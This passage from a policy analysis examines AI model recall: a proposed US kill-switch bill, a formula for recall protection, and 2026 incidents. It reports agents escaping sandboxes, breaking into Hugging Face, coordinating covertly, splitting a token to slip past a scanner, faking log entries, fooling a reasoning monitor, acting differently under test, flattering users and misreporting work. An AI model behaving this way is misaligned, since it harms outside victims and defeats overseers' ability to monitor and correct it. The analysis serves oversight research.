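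If Alexander is right, small failures give warning of misuse but not of the worst kind of misalignment, and the backstop argument depends on early warning of misalignment. But his argument is about a superintelligence that can judge accurately when to act, and less capable models can misjudge. A model might try to deceive its monitors and fail, or pursue an unintended goal without considering whether anyone will notice. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not wait for a decisive moment before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

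It is less clear what a developer can learn from failures like these. They show that a training method can produce agents that pursue a task recklessly, and they may prompt better monitoring, but they don't show whether a later model has a hidden long-term goal. Recalls could even make warnings rarer. If developers keep withdrawing and retraining the models that fail visibly, the models left in use will be those with no serious fault and those that conceal one well, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

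The premise therefore holds for misaligned models that are not yet skilled at concealment, and recalling one of these can prevent a larger failure. A model that is already skilled at concealment may not produce a small failure for the developer to respond to. In that case, the value of the earlier warnings depends on what the developer changed because of them.

### Studying and repairing a withdrawn model

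After a recall, the developer still has the weights and the records of what the model did. It can try to reproduce the failure, look for the root cause, retrain the model and test it again before restoring service. O'Brien and colleagues make this the last stage of their framework, along with a review of how the organisation responded. They expect outsiders to take part if the incident was severe and other companies' models are likely to have the same problem.

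The developer of an open-weight model can do the same research, since it has the same file, but it cannot stop the harm while it works or replace the faulty copies afterward. A recall allows both. Replacing the copies is particularly valuable for misalignment, because correcting one file can correct every copy that the developer hosts.

It is hard to know whether the repair has worked. Retraining may stop the behaviour that led to the recall without removing the goal behind it, just as training against dangerous answers can leave the dangerous skill in place. The developer must then rely on tests to tell a repaired model from one that has become better at concealment, and the model passed such tests before its first release. A cautious developer would work out why the model failed before returning it to service, even if the failure had stopped appearing. This could take a long time, and customers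 would be asking for the model back.

The developer could also destroy the weights. This would remove the risk that someone steals them or puts them back into service too early, but it would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed a legal power to recall models at a US Senate hearing in 2023. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a power. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft dated 13 July. It uses the term "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and its list of measures closely resembles the one by O'Brien and colleagues.

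The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) write rules within 90 days of enactment. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the work would fall to the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company under the rules would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
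- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the whole system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

In an emergency, DHS could order a company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The *AI Kill Switch Act* recognises four kinds, all of which must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws):

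- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. This is close to the usual definition of misalignment. Only unintended conduct in the second category has to cause a minimum amount of harm. Concealment from a monitor is enough by itself, so DHS could in principle act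 on a small warning before a large failure. The definition is so broad that an agent that deleted one file in pursuit of an unintended goal would seem to meet it, and only the proportionality requirement would then limit the order.

The emergency power applies less to misuse. If a terrorist jailbroke a model and killed ten people with its help, that might count as a covered incident, because the developer did not intend the model's conduct. DHS might also argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing an unintended goal, the criminal's. But the four categories mostly describe what a system does by itself. The bill deals with ordinary misuse through account suspensions, which also cover users who pose a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service. It thus divides remedies much as the shared-fault argument does, with account suspension for people who misuse a model and shutdown for models that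 act on unintended goals.

The sponsors present the bill as an answer to both problems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and says the bill addresses the problems they caused. In August, Lieu argued that the suspension had forced the government to improvise with a trade law, without defined thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

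However, the emergency power as drafted probably would not have applied to either incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in testing and covers systems that companies offer to third parties. Amazon's researchers brought the jailbreak of Fable 5 to light, and DHS would probably have to treat their work as testing. Anthropic also knew of no harmful result. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents in the breach had left theirs. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

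The bill applies only to the largest hosted models. Developing the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US market prices for cloud computing. The company must offer it to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developers that only publish weights, or that keep a model for their own use, are not covered. A firm that sold access to someone else's open-weight model could be covered, but DHS could then stop only that firm's service. DHS would have to review the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so the coverage could change.

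After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of how the system ran. Preserving the weights protects the evidence needed for a repair. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

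Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. The smallest company under the bill would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company with a hundred times as much revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The fine would therefore put much less pressure on the companies whose models have the most users.

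A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That may be soon enough to learn from a failure, but a fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The bill would also do little about a fault the company had not noticed.

Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the draft bill predates both Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI's identification of its models on 21 July, so the bill is not a clear example of a small disaster leading to action, the pattern Alexander's theory predicts. The breach did give the sponsors a reason for urgency, which Lieu used in a television interview when he said that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest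 post on 18 November. In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new members took their seats in January, because otherwise the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A measure of protection against misalignment

A legal power to order a recall helps only if somebody discovers the problem, the developer carries out the order, and the harm then stops. These conditions give a simple measure of how much a recall protects against a misaligned model:

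protection = chance of detection before irreversible harm × chance that the developer then acts × chance that no surviving copy can carry on the harm

A surviving copy is one that can still run after the recall. Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so the second applies only if the developer has detected the problem in time, and the third only if it has also recalled the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.21. Out of 100 misaligned models that would otherwise do irreversible harm, the developer detects 60 in time and recalls 42 of them, and in 21 of those cases no surviving copy can continue the harm. Recall therefore fails in 79 cases out of 100, although each chance looks moderately good by itself. Even if the developer detected every misaligned model in time and always recalled it, recall would fail half the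 time because surviving copies could continue the harm. For a model with published weights, the third chance is close to zero, and so is the product.

The conditions matter because the same qualities of a model can affect more than one step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all misaligned models are clumsy and half are skilled.

| Invented type of model | Detected in time | Developer then acts | No surviving copy | Protection |
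|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.567 |
| Skilled | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

Across all the models, the average chance of detection is 0.6 and the average chance of no surviving copy is 0.5, as in the first example, but the average protection is 0.294 instead of 0.21. This is because the models that the developer detects are mostly the clumsy ones, which rarely leave copies behind, so the chance of no surviving copy is 0.7 once the first two conditions hold. The average is also a poor guide to the danger, because recall protects against more than half of the clumsy models but only about one in fifty of the skilled ones, which could probably do the most harm.

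All three chances may fall as models become more capable. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests and hiding what it does, and it may take less time to do irreversible harm. Developers may become less willing to act, because customers will depend more on the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as more people use models, and use them for more sensitive work. A more capable model may also be better at copying itself to computers the developer does not control. If each chance in the first example fell by a fifth, protection would fall by almost half, from 0.21 to about 0.11.

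None of these declines is certain. Developers can use capable models to watch other models, and they may be quicker to withdraw a model that frightens them than one that embarrasses them. Better security could also keep the weights from getting out. But work on each step has to keep up with improvements in the models, and a large failure at one step can cancel progress at the other two.

The measure is strict, since it counts a recall as a failure if any surviving copy can carry on the harm. But the harm often depends on how many copies are running. A thousand agents breaking into computer systems do more damage than ten and are harder for defenders to deal with. In the first example, 21 of the 42 recalls leave a copy that can carry on the harm. If each of these 21 recalls still stops 80% of the copies, and harm is proportional to the number of copies still running, then recalls prevent about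 38% of the total harm instead of 21%.

A recall that misses some copies is worth much less if a single copy can do all the damage, for instance by publishing the design of a pathogen. If the remaining copies can multiply, the recall mostly gains people time to find them. After a recall cuts 1,000 copies to ten, the number has to double between six and seven times to return to 1,000. That takes more than half a year if it doubles every month, but less than a week if it doubles every day.

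## How long misaligned behaviour goes unnoticed

The first of the three chances in the measure of protection is the chance that the developer detects the misbehaviour in time. Incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how high it is.

The most fully documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the times of the main events to the minute. Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

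### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and many of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in the package store, reached the internet through it, and entered Hugging Face's systems using login details that people had carelessly exposed online.

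According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, so it was not a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. Nobody had asked for the attack either, which makes it a fairly clear case of misalignment.

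However, the incident shows how long OpenAI took to notice misbehaviour in its own test environment, where it had deliberately reduced its safeguards, rather than in a released product. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few employees used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that customers' requests pass through.

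### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. Agents in training were leaving one another messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

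The agents' activity then crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, so the responders took it offline and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
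| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt environment |
| 9 July | Agents run their own code in an outside customer's application on the cloud service Modal |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
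| 23 July | Staff report the whole family of research models shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another saved version from the same family |

The detection delay depends on which act counts as the first harmful one. OpenAI's agents first stole data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company took nine days from then to recognise what they had done. The delay was eleven days if measured from the intrusion on Modal. When the alert came on 19 July, the agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days, and 22 days had passed since an earlier alert that staff decided not to act on.

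The delay could be counted from still earlier, on 26 May, when agents used exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between this and the July break-in. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access at about the same time, so a delay counted from May would mostly measure how poorly the company shared information internally.

Nine days is short by the standards of many human break-ins, but long compared with the speed of the agents. Once they could run commands on a single Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI's alert, which was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside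 service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in.

So Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

The agents did more harm after the alert. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine their sandbox ran on. Most of the harm was reversible, in that OpenAI and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines. But nobody can be sure of undoing the exposure of private data, some of which the agents had moved through public pages.

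The last dates in the table also matter for recall. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model 14 days after the first theft from Hugging Face, and four days later it found a version it had missed. Only a few employees used the model, on machines the company controlled.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have been quicker

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have caught the behaviour. It says its filters for dangerous hacking work would have flagged the agents' answers. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its coding product, Codex, and found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex can also have a second model review risky actions before an agent takes them, and this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.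 The company calls the Codex results preliminary.

OpenAI also believes that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since extended this monitor to its tests.

These claims are plausible for this incident, but they are weaker evidence about future incidents. OpenAI tested its safeguards on behaviour it already knew about. Wijk and colleagues did not check the results, because the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with the company. This incident was also easy for the hacking filters to flag. Every ExploitGym task involves an attack on software, so the filters would flag even an agent that did exactly what it was asked.

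A misaligned agent may start from a harmless request. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files, so it tried to break out through the package store to get them. A filter would have to detect the attempt itself, because nothing was wrong with the request.

The June alert also shows that paging the security team does not guarantee a response. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, and it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. The 30-minute rule would have required staff to pause the run on 27 June, since they had confirmed that the scanning was real. They might still have restarted the tests too soon, as they did on 7 July.

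### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI published its account of the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In all four, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompts, it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual filters against hacking.

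| Model | What it did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
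| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

The January incident went unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic's July report dates the earliest of the other three incidents to April, so the longest delay among them was roughly 12 to 16 weeks. The report doesn't date the other two individually, and their delays may have been much shorter.

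Nobody complained in the meantime. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The malicious package was online for only about an hour before the public registry's security system automatically removed it, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Claude. Once Anthropic started looking, it found three of the incidents within a day. Most of the delay therefore came from nobody looking, which is fairly easy to fix. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of its test records as one measure that would have revealed the problem sooner.

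The search was less thorough than it seemed because the AI agents it relied on overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

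Anthropic also needed time to understand what it had found. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and wrote that they believed it. It withdrew that judgement in its September assessment, after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

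A developer that blames the setup for a model's misaligned behaviour will repair the setup rather than recall the model. Anthropic noticed the behaviour on 24 July but did not publicly call it misaligned until September.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests run by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming them.

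The table includes only cases that somebody eventually found. It leaves out any fault that has stayed hidden since 2025, so the typical delay is probably longer than the known cases suggest.

### Misalignment that leaves no visible damage

A break-in is fairly easy to recognise once somebody looks. An agent has entered a system without permission, software can check for that, and the system's owner has a reason to investigate. None of this is true when a model sabotages its own work. If it leaves a weakness in a program it was asked to write, the weakness looks like an ordinary bug, and those are common. Better sandboxes don't help, because the customer takes the program out of the sandbox to use it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the laboratories moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but that their ability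 to detect a loss of control has not improved as fast as the models' capabilities.

Biased advice is harder still to notice, because each answer may be defensible. Suppose two products are equally good and an unbiased model would recommend each half the time, but a misaligned model recommends one of them 52% of the time. An investigator would need about 2,500 comparable answers before the excess was even twice its normal random variation. A popular hosted model might produce that many in minutes. The harder part for the developer is to suspect this particular bias, pick out the comparable answers, and know what an unbiased model would have recommended. On a question of policy or business strategy, people may not agree on what an unbiased model would recommend.

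A developer can try to find a misaligned model by auditing it before release, monitoring it in use, or investigating after something has gone wrong. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight in this way. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, mainly weakens the audits. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

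Suppose a model sabotages 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and none that it thinks are tests. If auditors give it 1,000 test tasks and it takes them all to be real, they can expect to see 20 cases of sabotage. If it recognises 96% of them as tests, only 40 remain that it might sabotage, and there is a 45% chance that the auditors see no sabotage.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure the difference by examining its models' internal activity during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, a judging model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the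 behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because an audit is too reassuring if the model becomes more careful under test, and too alarming if the model takes the test less seriously because nobody can be hurt. The second case is plausible, since Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while insisting that they were simulated.

Monitoring models in use has the advantage that the stakes are real, but it is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong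 competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measures what a model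 can do when told to escape, so it provides little evidence of how often one would try. It suggests that a monitor needs more than a list of the agent's actions.

Misaligned behaviour can go unnoticed even when monitors also read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the records of three of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written so persuasively about being in a simulation that the monitor treated the claim as true. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

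If models' words become less informative, developers can try interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity to work out what it is representing or planning. In Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's team explains that it has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards tools that can help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that the team fears models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Tools that translate internal activity into text have become good enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on them, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

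The investigation of Mythos 5 supports that caution. Anthropic knew which actions to examine and had full access to the model, yet its interpretability work only "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote sometimes differed from its internal state. Finding a hidden bias in a model that nobody suspects would be much harder.

### Whether developers find misuse sooner

The argument that recall mainly protects against misuse would be stronger if developers usually found misuse much faster than misaligned behaviour. One reason to expect this is that a request for ransomware is itself evidence of misuse, whereas a misaligned model can sabotage an innocent request. Another is that criminals tend to reuse accounts and methods, so finding one case can lead to others.

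A case from 2025 gives only partial support. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It published its findings in November. By the time Anthropic investigated, the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. They had told Claude they were doing defensive security testing, so their requests looked more innocent than they were.

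Anthropic says when it detected the campaign but not when the first attack happened, so the detection delay is unknown. Anthropic then took about ten days to map the campaign and close the accounts, and OpenAI took ten days from its alert on 19 July to shut down the last version of its research model. In both cases the developer found the problem only after outsiders had been harmed.

When the harm is a break-in, the safeguards against misuse and misalignment are also much the same. Anthropic built the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 to stop human attackers, but it believes they would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A developer that watches for hacking will often catch it whether a person or a model started it. So for visible harms, the evidence does not show that misuse is found much sooner than misaligned behaviour.

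Misaligned behaviour probably goes unnoticed for longer than misuse, especially when the harm is subtle. A person who misuses a model usually has to ask for what they want, even if they disguise the request, and the developer keeps a record of it. A misaligned model can slightly bias its advice without being asked to, so there is no such request for the developer to find.

### Searching the records of a hosted model

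A developer that hosts its model can find misbehaviour that monitoring missed by searching its records again once it knows what to look for. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs and found that forms of cheating had become more common during training. Anthropic found an attack that was more than six months old. It would probably never have learned of the attack without its records, since no victim had come forward.

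A search of a model's records can establish what happened and also inform the choice between a full recall and a narrower restriction. If the same fault appears in many unrelated runs, the cause is probably in the weights, which favours a full recall. A narrower restriction may be enough if the search finds only one case in hundreds of millions of records.

However, the records have to be accurate. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to make the log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records they read. All the cases they found were small trials, and the deception was aimed at the automated scorer rather than human investigators. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues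 found altered outputs in the records OpenAI had given them.

Searches on this scale also depend on AI. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it read. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

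Developers also have not shown that they can search customers' work as thoroughly as their own. The records that Anthropic lists in its large search came mainly from testing and training. A developer can search only the customer conversations that it has agreed to keep and is allowed to read.

The developer has no such records for downloaded copies. It can test its own copy of the weights for a fault that someone reports, but it cannot find out how often the fault has done harm elsewhere. Each business that runs a copy has only its own logs, if it keeps any. If a bias shows up only across thousands of answers, those answers could be spread over hundreds of businesses, each with too few to notice it.

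## Whether a developer would withdraw a misbehaving model

A developer that finds a fault in a model still has to decide to withdraw it, and the probability that it will is the second term in the measure of protection. OpenAI has several times stopped or held back a model because of the model's own behavior, but mostly before customers had it. The main exception is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

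### The GPT-4o rollback

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not intended the behaviour, so it counts as misalignment, though a much milder form than a model with a hidden plan. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several training changes that had each looked harmless, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

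OpenAI sent out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on 29 April the chief executive, Sam Altman, said free users had the old version again and paying users would have it later that day. OpenAI describes the rollback as the company's decision and names no individual.

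This was a recall, though an easy one. Customers had been using the previous version the week before, so they lost very little by going back to it, and many had been complaining.

OpenAI had found it harder to stop the update before release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the test scores were good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision. Commercial signals are a poor guide to a fault like this one, because flattery pleases the people who rate the model.

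At the time, the tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception, but mainly to track progress. Its formal grounds for stopping a model therefore covered misuse much better than misalignment. After the rollback, it promised to treat deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even without precise measurements.

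### Two models that customers never had

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, disclosed that the company had paused a research model built to work alone for long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gives no date for the pause, but it restored access several weeks before publishing the post, so the pause probably began no later than June.

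One of the model's tasks was to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. To do this, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then got out. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in several later record-breaking entries, so switching off the model could not have taken the method back.

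On another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused the model for the limited group of staff using it. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When it replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model tried to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out.

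The post appeared the day before OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the hacking tests that led to the break-in, so the fix covered only one of the ways the company used its models.

GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to reaching customers. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was to run in both ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

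OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it worse than its predecessor in two respects. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done, and it acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Pearl (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI had a faulty product and deserves credit for not shipping it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. The press coverage does not show who made the final decision or how long it took.

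OpenAI gave up an improved product when it cancelled the model, but customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company could also go on launching products without the cancelled model. On 29 September, a day after news of the cancellation broke, OpenAI (2026) added a description of its new always-on agents, called dots, to the safety documents for GPT-6 Astra, which powers them.

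### GPT-5.6 Sol after the break-in

The July break-in is a better test of willingness to recall, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, to the public on 9 July. The agents began compromising Hugging Face's production systems two days later.

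OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had done most of the damage. The responses listed in OpenAI's July statement (2026) include tighter controls on its own infrastructure and help for Hugging Face, but no restriction on customers' use of Sol. On 6 August, paying ChatGPT users received an updated Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the update as a more capable model with wider access, and notes that Codex and ChatGPT Work were still running the July version.

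OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the company's reasonable defence that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the break-in. If so, a recall would have taken the model away from everyone to stop something the safeguards already stopped. But the fault was in Sol itself. OpenAI later gave it nearly impossible hacking tasks in a simulated setting that also contained honeypots, tempting targets planted to see whether a model would attack them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the honeypots in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

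OpenAI shut down the research model, which had no customers, but kept the model that did. This is compatible with reluctance to recall a model that has customers, but does not prove it, because the research model was also more capable and did far more of the damage.

OpenAI was willing to accept other delays after the break-in. It paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release. These measures slowed future products but did not affect existing ones.

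| Model | Who had it | What OpenAI did | Recall of a released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
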